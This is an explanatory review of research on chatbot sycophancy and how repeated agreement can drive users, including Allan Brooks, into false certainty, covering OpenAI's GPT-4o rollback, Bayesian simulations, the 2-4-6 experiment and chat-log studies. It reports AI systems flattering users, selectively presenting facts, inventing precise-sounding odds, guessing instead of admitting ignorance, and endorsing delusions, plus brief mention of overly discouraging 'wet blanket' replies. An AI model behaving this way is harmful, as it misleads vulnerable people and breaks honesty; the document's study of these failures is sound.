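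OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described the training in more detail. OpenAI combines several reward signals, which score replies on matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

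The same preference for agreeable replies also helped the update pass its tests. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI had asked users whether they liked the replies both to train the model and to decide whether to release it, so the release check was unlikely to catch a fault that user feedback had introduced in training.

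This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and the company called its diagnosis of the training an early assessment. It did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal. The withdrawn update also cannot explain every later case. Brooks asked about pi on 6 May, a week after the rollback, so the version of ChatGPT that called his ideas revolutionary was not the withdrawn one.

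### Training a model to sound warm

A chatbot can become more sycophantic even when nobody rewards it for agreeing. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote replies from real conversations in a warmer style, with more empathy and informal language, while trying to keep the content the same. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on these examples and compared each with its original version on questions about general facts, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

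The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than those of the original models, which ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user sounded sad and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except for one small model, so a developer relying on those tests would probably have missed the problem.

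Training of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models did about as well as the originals or better. Warmth is therefore the likely cause, though the warm and cold examples may have differed in other ways. Ibrahim and colleagues had expected the result because people often soften or withhold unwelcome facts when they want to seem kind. Warmth and accommodation therefore tend to occur together in human writing, and a model trained to sound warm may also learn to accommodate.

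This matters for the cases in the last section because people in distress are more likely to write sad messages and want a warm reply. But the experiment used single questions with known answers, so it did not test what happens over weeks of conversation.

### How much newer models agree

Sycophancy now varies widely between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages designed to tempt a chatbot into agreeing and gave them to 14 models, the newest of which were Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They counted a reply as sycophantic only if it accepted or failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The rate ranged from 0.18% for one model to almost 48% for another. Because the messages were written to provoke sycophancy, these rates do not measure how often it happens in everyday use.

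How the user framed the claim made a large difference. On average, the models agreed inappropriately with 14% of messages that signalled openness to disagreement and 34% of those that signalled disagreement would be unwelcome. Users who have stopped wanting objections are therefore less likely to get them, even though they may need them most.

Many chatbots also keep a profile of the user or a memory of earlier chats. Adding a one-paragraph profile that matched the writer of the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. Agreement rose in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. The users were invented and the profiles were unusually complete, so real memory features may have weaker effects.

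Developers report progress on newer models. Anthropic described sycophancy as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also found a slight increase in what it calls "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A model can become less sycophantic by being more negative about everything, including ideas that deserve encouragement, so a low sycophancy score does not by itself show that the model judges claims well.

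### Four things people call validation

Critics often fault chatbots for "validating" their users, a word that covers at least four acts: acknowledging a feeling, agreeing with a claim, adding support for the claim, and praising the person who made it. Suppose a woman writes, "The street lamp outside goes off when I think about my dad. That's four times this week. He died in March and I'm barely sleeping. I think it's him."

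| Act | How the reply might read | Effect on the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging the feeling | "You must miss him terribly, and you sound exhausted." | Little or none |
| Agreeing with the claim | "Yes, I think he is reaching out to you." | Direct: someone else now appears to believe it |
| Adding support | "The odds of that happening four times in a week are about 1 in 12,000." | Direct: she has a new reason, which she can repeat to others |
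| Praising the person | "Most people would have missed this. You are unusually perceptive." | Indirect: she may trust her own judgement more and other people's less |

Added support probably does the most lasting damage. The woman may discount a bare "yes" as an opinion if she knows that chatbots are agreeable, but the odds look like a fact about the lamp. If her sister objects that it is a coincidence, the woman can answer with the odds.

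A chatbot can also support a belief while refusing to agree with it. ChatGPT warned Ms. A, the patient looking for her brother, but also gave her a list of his supposed online traces. It agreed with Stein-Erik Soelberg that there was something to find in his restaurant receipt, and it supplied the findings. Praise supports a belief less directly. ChatGPT gave Brooks a list of great minds without degrees, which contained no evidence for his theory but made his lack of training look like a poor reason to doubt it.

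Acknowledging a feeling is usually harmless and often kind, but a sentence about feelings can also imply that the disputed claim is true. "How comforting to have him near you again" sounds like sympathy, but it implies that the father is there. A better reply would acknowledge her grief and tiredness and mention that ageing street lamps often switch off and on by themselves.

Researchers can measure these acts separately. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini under different standing instructions on thousands of requests for advice and statements of opinion. With no special instructions, the model affirmed the user in 78% of replies and accepted the user's assumptions without question in 50%. Instructions to put accuracy first reduced these figures to 50% and 20%.

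They also compared mildly and strongly sycophantic versions of the model. Both affirmed the user in 94% of replies. But when a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer to a factual question, the mild version ended with the right answer 45% of the time and the strong version 9%. How supportive a chatbot sounds therefore doesn't reliably show whether it will give up a correct answer.

### Why fluent and detailed text sounds like knowledge

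When a person gives specific details, it is often a reasonable sign that they know the subject. A plumber who names the faulty valve and the year the manufacturer recalled it has probably dealt with one before. Learning such details takes effort, and a plumber who makes them up risks being found out. A language model can produce a valve name and a recall year as easily as any other words, and in the same assured tone whether or not they are correct. Readers still respond to these details as if they came from a plumber.

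Experience with the chatbot can strengthen this response. Brooks could see whether a recipe worked. He could not judge the number theory that way, but it came from the same source and was just as fluent.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even though the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. They also overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its ordinary explanations. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people judged more accurately how likely the answers were to be correct.

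Length can be a weak clue to an answer's accuracy. In the warmth experiments, Ibrahim and colleagues found that the error rate was about a third of a percentage point lower for each extra 100 characters. By that measure, an extra 1,000 characters should make a reader only slightly more confident in an answer.

A chatbot's confidence can also affect how sure people are of their own judgement. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which participants made decisions with help from an AI system that stated its confidence. Participants' confidence in their own decisions moved towards the system's and stayed there after the system stopped helping. The effect was weaker when they got immediate feedback on whether each decision was right, which users with a grand theory rarely get.

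The invented odds for the street lamp are false precision, an exact figure for something nobody could know. To calculate the odds, someone would need to know how often the lamp goes off and how often the woman thinks about her father. If the lamp goes off three times an evening and she is thinking about him a quarter of the time, the two will coincide about five times a week by chance. Four coincidences would then be ordinary, though under other assumptions they would be remarkable. The chatbot has no information about either quantity, so "1 in 12,000" is no better founded than "1 in 3", but it looks like the result of a calculation.

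There is some evidence that false precision matters outside invented examples. Augustin and colleagues summarise a study in which researchers searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's view of reality. The main source of this potential was sycophantic validation, followed by false precision, which the researchers describe as "unwarranted specificity for inherently unknowable claims". The study did not measure what users went on to believe.

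### How often models guess

False precision would do less harm if chatbots regularly admitted what they did not know. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often they do. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know. It is easier to understand as a guessing rate.

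In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the guessing rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. The rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a model with this rate that answered 60 questions out of 100 correctly would give about 24 wrong answers and admit ignorance on the other 16. Astra ranked second among all models for the number of facts it got right, behind Claude Fable 5.2. A very knowledgeable model can be especially hard to doubt because its guesses are mixed with so many correct answers.

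Some models guess far less. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from October 2026, gave guessing rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Current language models therefore need not guess often. But rankings may give developers some reason to tolerate frequent guessing, because the overall index that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October counts correct answers on this test twice as much as avoiding wrong guesses.

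The test covers questions with known answers, so it does not measure how a model responds when someone asks whether a dead relative is controlling a street lamp. How often a model guesses at obscure facts might not predict how well it handles that question, or whether it would agree if the user pressed it to.

### Do users notice sycophancy and reward it?

User ratings would help remove sycophancy if people disliked it as soon as they encountered it. Naveed and Fain tested whether they do, using human participants as well as benchmarks. They randomly assigned 200 people to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the ordinary model, one instructed to put accuracy first, one that was mildly sycophantic, and one that was strongly sycophantic. Each participant discussed three policy questions with the assigned version, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and then rated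 it.

The accuracy-first version had been by far the most reliable when a simulated user argued for a wrong answer, ending with the right one 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary model. But participants liked it least. On a five-point scale, they gave it an average of 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version, and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary model.

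However, the participants rated the two sycophantic versions about the same as the ordinary model, even though the strong version had instructions to agree at the expense of the facts. Naveed and Fain did not ask participants whether they had noticed the agreement, so it is unclear whether participants missed it or did not mind it. Participants also had little chance to catch the assistant in an error, because the policy questions had no agreed answers.

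People may have rated the accuracy-first version lower at least as much for its tone as for its disagreement. It was instructed to be respectful, but the experiment did not vary tone and agreement separately. Reliability and ratings also came from different tasks, and the results do not show that anyone preferred an answer they knew to be wrong.

Participants' confidence in their opinions rose by an average of about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the four versions. Confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 4% of those with the ordinary model, but the overall difference between the four versions narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. Opinions changed about equally often with all four. The conversations covered familiar subjects and lasted at most seven exchanges. Larger trials have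 separately tested how sycophancy affects attitudes and choices.

In a second study, 198 people used the same four versions for feedback on emails they had written. Those with the accuracy-first version added more text than those with the mildly sycophantic one, but their finished emails were no better. Accurate criticism may bring little immediate benefit on an easy task, which would give users even less reason to prefer it.

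A company that trained a chatbot on ratings like these would penalise the version that best resisted pressure to give a wrong answer. It would have no clear reason to make the ordinary model more sycophantic, since participants did not rate a more sycophantic version higher. But the ordinary model already accepted users' assumptions in half of its replies, and the company could not have learned from the ratings that this was a fault.

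## How repeated agreement turns a guess into certainty

One agreeable reply rarely changes a belief much. Even Allan Brooks was still sceptical after hours of praise from ChatGPT. Several research groups have used mathematical models to work out how small changes can add up to certainty, and whether this happens only to people who reason badly.

### How evidence should change a belief

Most of these models assume that the user follows Bayesian updating, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. The rule is easiest to state in odds:

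new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of this evidence if it is false)

Suppose a woman has no idea whether a flu vaccine is dangerous, so she puts the odds that it is at 1 to 1, or 50%. She then reads a worrying headline about it. If worrying headlines appear on three days in five when a vaccine is dangerous and on two days in five when it is safe, with reassuring ones on the other days, the headline is 1.5 times as likely if the vaccine is dangerous. Her odds rise to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. A second worrying headline raises them to 2.25 to 1, or 69%, and a reassuring one then brings her back to 60%. This reasoning is sound as long as she comes across the headlines by chance. If a friend picks out the worrying ones for her, each is weaker evidence than she thinks.

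### A simulated user and a sycophantic bot

In February 2026, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, turned this into a model of a conversation. A simulated user talks to a bot about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulation they are safe, but the user starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

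1. The user voices an opinion. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so and a 30% chance that she says they are safe.
2. The bot privately collects two facts that bear on the question. Each has a three in five chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The bot chooses what to report.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes's rule, and the next round begins.

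The sycophancy rate is the chance that, in each round, the bot chooses the reply that most supports the opinion the user has just voiced. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully. The bot does not favor either answer, so if she says in the next round that vaccines are safe, a sycophantic reply will support that instead.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 sycophancy rates, from 0% to 100%. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user reached 99% confidence in the false answer. At that level she might act on it, for example by cancelling a vaccination appointment.

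They also varied the bot and the user. A fabricating bot can make up a fact if that best supports the user, while a truthful bot can only choose between the two real facts. A naive user assumes the bot is impartial, while an informed user knows it may be sycophantic and tries to estimate how often it is.

| User | Bot | How often users became 99% sure of the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Fabricating | Rises with the sycophancy rate, to half of all conversations at 100% |
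| Naive | Truthful | Lower, but also rises with the sycophancy rate |
| Informed | Fabricating | Much lower; clearly above the level for an impartial bot at sycophancy rates of 10% to 50%, and falling from 60% |
| Informed | Truthful | Lower than for naive users, but higher than with the fabricating bot; clearly above the impartial level from a rate of 20% |

Naive users spiraled significantly more often with a bot that was sycophantic even 10% of the time than with an impartial one, whether or not the sycophantic bot could fabricate. At a rate of 100%, the fabricating bot's reports don't depend on the truth at all, so the user is as likely to become certain of the wrong answer as of the right one. Simulated users tended to become sure quickly, some of the truth and others of the falsehood.

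False information alone could have caused this, so Chandra and colleagues added a bot that fabricated facts at random, whatever the user had said. Naive users spiralled with this bot too, but less often than with the sycophantic one at every rate above zero. The difference comes from feedback, because a sycophantic falsehood that pushes the user towards the wrong answer makes her more likely to voice that answer and have it confirmed. A random falsehood may also push her towards the wrong answer, but it does not make the next falsehood more likely to push her the same way.

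The Decoder's headline, *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*, overstates the result. Chandra and colleagues ran simulations showing that sycophancy can produce false certainty under the model's assumptions. The simulations don't measure how often this happens among real users, as the article acknowledges.

### How true facts can mislead

A bot limited to true statements can make a careful reasoner certain of something false. A calculation that uses the paper's numbers, but is not in the paper, shows how. It assumes a naive user and a truthful bot that is sycophantic in every round.

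Each fact that supports the falsehood multiplies the odds the user gives it by 1.5, and each fact that supports the truth divides them by 1.5. If she hears twelve more facts for the falsehood than against it, those odds rise from 1:1 to about 130:1, and her confidence in it rises from 50% to just over 99%. An impartial bot seldom presents that many more facts for the falsehood than against it, because most facts support the truth.

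In each round, the sycophantic bot chooses between two facts. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, it gives her a worrying fact if it has one. Both facts are reassuring in 36% of rounds (0.6 × 0.6), so she hears a worrying fact in 64% of rounds, even though only 40% of all the facts are worrying. When she says that vaccines are safe, she hears a reassuring fact in 84% of rounds.

Count each worrying fact as one step towards the falsehood and each reassuring fact as one step back. If *p* is her confidence in the falsehood, and so also the chance that she voices it, her average movement towards the falsehood in a round is:

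*p* × (0.64 − 0.36) − (1 − *p*) × (0.84 − 0.16) = 0.96*p* − 0.68

At 50% confidence this comes to −0.2, so on average she moves towards the truth, exactly as fast as she would with an impartial bot. The movement slows as her confidence in the falsehood grows, and above about 71% she moves towards the falsehood on average. Three more worrying facts than reassuring ones are enough to take her from 50% to 77%, which can easily happen by chance in the first few rounds. After that, the bot's choices tend to raise her confidence further. With no limit on the number of rounds, about 15% of users who start at 50% would eventually become 99% sure of the falsehood, compared with 0.8% of those who talk to an impartial bot.

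Everything the bot reported was true. The user went wrong because she assumed the bot had picked each fact at random, when it had often left out another that pointed the other way.

The same calculation shows why isolation matters. Suppose that in each round she also comes across one randomly chosen fact from another source, such as a newspaper or a doctor. Each fact moves her an average of 0.2 steps towards the truth, so the expression becomes 0.96*p* − 0.88. She now starts to drift towards the falsehood at about 92% instead of 71%, and the share of users who eventually pass 99% falls from 15% to about 6%. With two outside facts per round, she moves towards the truth on average at every level of confidence, though she could still become more confident in the falsehood by chance.

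The effect depends on how much of the user's information on the question comes from the bot. Two outside facts a week would have little effect on someone who exchanges hundreds of messages a day with it. Brooks, who spent most of his waking day with ChatGPT, was close to having no outside facts at all.

### Why a warning helps but is not enough

Unlike the naive user, the informed user revises her estimate of the bot's sycophancy rate along with her belief about vaccines. She starts by considering every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. If the bot nearly always supports whatever she has just said, she concludes that it is sycophantic and gives its replies less weight. In the simulations, this defence worked well against very sycophantic bots. Users usually recognised them, and their belief about vaccines stayed near 50% because they had no source they could rely on.

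A moderately sycophantic bot is harder to recognise because its agreement could mean either that it is flattering the user or that she is right. Several confirmations in a row make both more likely. The two are especially hard to tell apart when the bot states only true facts. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selected facts leave fainter statistical traces of sycophancy than invented ones. The calculation above supports this, since even a truthful bot that agrees whenever it can has to contradict a mistaken user in 36% of rounds, which makes it look impartial.

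Chandra and colleagues compare the result to "Bayesian persuasion", which the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow described in 2011 with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Suppose that 30 of 100 defendants are guilty and that the judge convicts only when guilt is more likely than not. Without further evidence, she convicts nobody. The prosecutor chooses a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 29 innocent ones. The judge knows exactly how the test works, but she convicts all 59 because slightly more than half of them are guilty. A perfect test would have led to only 30 convictions.

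The comparison also shows how limited this kind of persuasion is. The judge is right that a flagged defendant is about 51% likely to be guilty, and an ideal informed user who is 99% sure of something is likewise usually right. By Bayes's rule, she can become 99% sure of the falsehood in at most about 1 conversation in 99, averaged over all the sycophancy rates she considered possible at the start. A warning therefore removes most of the danger for this user.

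Chandra and colleagues reply that a small increase still matters at scale, and quote OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. Their argument holds only if the model's percentages apply to real users, which nobody has shown. Real users may also do worse than the model's ideal user after a warning. Brooks continued to spiral after he began to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering him. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed users' online discussions and found that some people who notice sycophancy stop trusting the replies, while others welcome it.

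### Examples drawn from the user's own guess

People often ask a chatbot for examples to help them choose among several possible answers. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) examines what happens if the chatbot picks examples that fit the user's current guess instead of drawing them from the world.

Call the user's guess *h\** and each example *d*. An unbiased source draws *d* from the process that actually produces the data. A user who keeps updating on such examples will in time favour the explanation that is closest to the truth. A sycophantic source draws *d* from the examples one would expect if *h\** were true. The user does not know this and updates as before. Batista and Griffiths proved that, averaged over the guesses people might start with and the examples they might receive, the probability of each explanation after the update is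 exactly what it was before:

average of P(*h* | old data, new example) = P(*h* | old data)

The group's average belief stays the same, but individual beliefs change a great deal. Imagine 100 people who have seen the same evidence and consider one explanation 70% likely and another 30% likely. About 70 of them tell the chatbot that they favour the first, and about 30 the second. Each then receives a long series of examples that fit the explanation they named. By the end, about 70 are almost certain of the first explanation and about 30 of the second. As a group they know no more than before, although everyone feels that they have learned something. This can happen even if none of them is stubborn or wants a particular answer.

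Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people, using a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. The experimenter has a secret rule for sets of three numbers, and 2-4-6 fits it. In Wason's version, people propose further sets and learn whether each one fits. They mostly propose sets that match their guess at the rule, such as 8-10-12 for "even numbers that go up by two". These sets fit, but they would also fit many broader rules, so people become surer of a guess that is too narrow.

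In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even. Participants did not propose any sets themselves. They stated a guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and received another set from GPT-5.1, for three rounds in all. The researchers gave the chatbot one of five sets of instructions:

| Version of the chatbot | Sets it showed | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
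| Random | Even numbers from a fixed random list, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Contradicting | Sets that fit the rule but not the guess, such as 2-8-14 for "goes up by two" | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | The chatbot's own choice, with enthusiastic praise | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Sets that fit both the rule and the guess, such as 8-10-12 | 8.4% |
| Default | The chatbot's own choice, with no special instructions | 5.9% |

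Participants were five times as likely to find the rule with random examples as with the default chatbot. Their confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points with the default chatbot and 9.5 with the confirming one, but fell by 20.6 points with the contradicting one and 56.8 with random examples. Most people who saw random examples still did not find the rule, but they learned that their guess was wrong. For someone at risk of forming a belief detached from evidence, losing confidence in a wrong guess may matter more than finding the right answer.

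Not all of the differences in the table are reliable. Contrary to one of Batista and Griffiths's main predictions, the confirming version did not do significantly worse than the contradicting one. It also did not differ significantly from the default. The default chatbot did significantly worse than the contradicting version, but only in a test that looked for a difference in that one direction. The difference between the default and random versions was large and highly significant, though Batista and Griffiths had not listed that comparison among their main predictions before the experiment. More people dropped out of the random group than the others. Even if a fifth of the group had left and none of them would have found the rule, its success rate would still have been about 24%.

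Participants who used the agreeable chatbot, which praised their thinking, found the rule twice as often as those who used the default one, although Batista and Griffiths do not report a direct test comparing the two. Praise therefore does not seem to have kept people from finding the rule. The choice of examples is a better explanation. A chatbot can choose unhelpful examples while keeping a neutral tone, so a user on guard against flattery could easily miss the problem.

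The experiment shows that an ordinary chatbot, without any instruction to flatter, can leave people surer of a wrong answer after only three rounds. But the puzzle took about five minutes, and nothing depended on the answer. Unlike real users, participants could not ask the chatbot for a set of numbers that would disprove their guess. Every set also fitted the true rule, so the chatbot never supported a claim with no truth in it. Someone who thinks the rule is "even numbers that go up by two" has a belief that is too narrow, which is a much smaller error than believing that they have broken the world's encryption.

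### Small biases that grow between people and AI

Errors can also grow when the AI is not responding to the user's opinion. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In the first, 50 participants saw each group of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether it looked more happy or more sad on average. Exactly half of the groups were sad, but participants answered "sad" 53% of the time.

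The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these judgements, and it answered "sad" for 65% of new groups. It did so because the human answers were inconsistent, and a network that cannot predict individual answers well can reduce its errors by favouring the more common one. In an extreme test, Glickman and Sharot trained a network on random answers, 53% of which were "sad". The network had nothing to learn except that slight lean, and it answered "sad" every time.

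A new set of participants judged the faces, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Before seeing the network's answer for each group of faces, they answered "sad" about 51% of the time at first and 61% by the last block of trials, so they had absorbed its bias and were not just copying it. No such drift occurred when the answers came from other people.

The figure rose only to 55% when the researchers labelled the network's answers as another person's. Participants changed their answer in 33% of cases when the network disagreed with them, compared with 11% when another person did.

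In a second task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. An algorithm that consistently overestimated the percentage made their own estimates too high, while an accurate algorithm improved them. The two effects were equally large, but participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. This is a problem for any defence that relies on users to correct for a chatbot's influence, because they may not know how large that influence is.

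The experiments did not involve a chatbot, and the network gave the same answer whatever the participant thought. The network passed bias from one group of people to another, whereas in a delusional spiral a person's own error is returned to them in a stronger form. A shift of ten percentage points in judgements of faces is also modest. The experiments support one part of the models, the idea that people learn from an AI's systematic errors as readily as from its accurate answers.

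### How much depends on the assumptions

Chandra and colleagues' simulated users differ from real ones in several ways. Some of these differences make the danger look greater than it is, and others make it look smaller.

Because the model allows only two answers, doubting the falsehood means stating the truth. A user who is 80% sure that vaccines are dangerous still says they are safe in one round out of five, and the sycophantic bot then looks for evidence that vaccines are safe. Real chatbots have not always responded to doubt this way. When Brooks expressed doubts, ChatGPT reassured him. A bot that defends the user's theory when she questions it would be more dangerous than the one in the model.

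The simulated user sometimes voices the answer she considers less likely, which also protects her. If she always voiced the answer she considered more likely, the truthful bot in the earlier calculation would push her towards the falsehood once her confidence in the falsehood passed 50%, instead of 71%. People who have told friends and family about a discovery probably voice the opposite view less often than she does.

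Other assumptions exaggerate the danger. In the model, each reply counts as a new and independent fact, but much of what a chatbot writes in a long conversation restates what it or the user has already written. Twelve such replies should barely change a Bayesian user's belief, so the calculation applies to them only if the user mistakes repetition for new evidence.

Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic bot. That claim is too strong for the naive user, who reasons perfectly from a false assumption, because a less logical person who ignored the bot would stay at 50% and never spiral.

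Batista and Griffiths cite research on search engines which found that people who want to know about caffeine and health in general type in terms such as "caffeine health risks". They do not notice or correct for the effect of their wording on the results. This suggests that people can overlook selection even when they caused it themselves, so the naive user, who treats selected facts as a fair sample, is fairly realistic in this respect.

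The model's sycophancy rate is also hard to match to real chatbots. Chandra and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 50% to 70% for leading models, but newer tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues found lower rates that differed enormously between models. Because the rate is fixed, the model leaves out another possible feedback loop. In Gallacher's extension of the model, the bot becomes more sycophantic when sycophancy satisfies the user, and false certainty then develops faster.

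Is there a level of sycophancy low enough to be safe? The models give different answers. In Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, the user's belief is a number *H*, the logarithm of the odds. It is zero when she is undecided and positive when she leans towards the falsehood. For a user with no initial preference, it changes over time as follows:

d*H*/d*t* = *aH* − 2*r* sinh *H*

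The first term is the feedback. Its strength, *a*, is the bot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's liking for flattery. The second term pulls the user back towards doubt, and *r* sets how strongly. When *H* is close to zero, sinh *H* is almost equal to *H*, so if *a* is less than 2*r*, a slight lean fades and sycophancy does no lasting harm. If *a* is greater than 2*r*, the lean grows.

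Chandra and colleagues found no such safe zone for naive users, even at a rate of 10%. The models give different results because Ghosh and colleagues assume that people drift back towards doubt on their own, while Chandra and colleagues assume that a user's confidence stays the same until new evidence arrives. Neither team fitted its model to data on real people's beliefs, so it is still unclear whether a safe level exists.

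The two models give consistent results about outside evidence. In Ghosh and colleagues' model, strong and genuine evidence can bring a user back from a firmly held false belief. True evidence helps much less if the bot selects it to match her belief, because it then adds to the feedback.

*Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026), a second paper by the same three researchers, simulates people who each talk both to a chatbot and to contacts in a social network. Contacts alone did not prevent a shared false belief, because chatbots were influencing the contacts too. The group recovered when the researchers made a small number of well-connected people "teachers", who moved steadily towards the truth and ignored the opinions around them. Recovery is partly built into that assumption, but the result without teachers is informative, because a friend who has heard the story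 only from the user, as Brooks's friends had, is not an independent source either.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial test of this feedback in real conversations, using 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusional idea. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the sequence of messages much better than one in which only users influenced chatbots, as one would expect if agreement strengthens belief and belief invites more agreement.

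This evidence about order and prediction does not prove that the chatbots' messages caused the users' later ones. Something outside the conversation, such as a worsening illness, could have affected what people wrote in ways the model could not detect. The labels were also imperfect.

In the logs of real conversations, the strongest influence over time was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. The simulation by Chandra and colleagues could not have produced this pattern, because its bot responds only to the user's latest opinion and keeps no record of its own replies.

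## How the story grows and survives objections in long conversations

The simulations in the last section track a user's confidence in a single claim, such as that a vaccine is dangerous. Real users can come to believe a whole story made up of many claims. Allan Brooks began with a remark about numbers, and within three weeks he had a named theory, a list of inventions, a partner called Lawrence and an explanation for why nobody answered his emails. A story like this is harder to give up than a single claim because each part gives the user a reason to believe the others.

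### Nineteen users' chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how such stories develop. It analyses the logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The typical conversation had 14 messages, but the longest had 5,067, and one user's logs made up almost a third of the total. Nine logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and nine involved the idea that AI is conscious.

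The researchers wrote 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do, such as claiming to have feelings. Google's Gemini 3 Flash read every message together with the three before it and scored each code's fit from 0 to 10. The cutoff for a match was 7 for most codes and 9 for the rest. To check these labels, the researchers judged 560 messages by hand, with three people rating each one. Gemini agreed with the majority on 77.9% of them.

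Gemini's errors were mostly false alarms. It missed only 8 of the 191 matches that human raters found, but reported 116 that they did not. In the half of the sample that the researchers picked at random, the raters found 25 matches and Gemini found 49. The shares in the table, which are averages across the 19 users, are therefore probably too high. The last column shows how many of Gemini's matches the raters confirmed in this check.

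| What the message does | Share of that speaker's messages | Matches confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot brings up awakening, emergence or similar themes | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot attributes grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot restates what the user wrote | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
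| Chatbot claims or implies feelings or consciousness | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
| Chatbot dismisses counter-evidence | 2.7% | No matches in the sample |

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contain some form of sycophancy. More than 45% of all messages, from users and chatbots together, show what Moore and colleagues count as signs of delusion, a broad category that includes talk of awakening and treating the chatbot as a person. The chatbots endorsed delusions about twice as often as the users did, but this does not show who introduced them. Chatbots also usually write much longer messages than users, which leaves more room for an endorsement.

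All 19 logs came from people who reported harm, and the researchers left out logs without evidence of delusion. They did not code ordinary conversations for comparison, so it is unclear whether it is unusual for a chatbot to affirm the user in 65% of its messages. GPT-4o wrote most of the replies whose model is known. The logs contain no diagnoses, and the researchers could identify which kinds of message occur together but not whether one causes another.

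### How an invented detail becomes a fact

Suppose a chatbot tells the woman with the street lamp that the odds of four coincidences in a week are about 1 in 12,000. The next evening she writes, "Given those odds, what might Dad be trying to tell me?" The odds and the father's intentions are now both part of the context, and the most natural continuation is a guess at his message. If the chatbot suggests that he is worried about her sleep, she may mention this the following day as something they have established, although neither of them argued for it and each message only built on the one before.

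Early chatbots soon lost such details. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, point out that the original ChatGPT could process only about 3,000 words at once, so it could no longer use the start of a conversation after a handful of exchanges. Some models can now process more than a million tokens (words and word fragments), so an invented detail can stay in their context for weeks.

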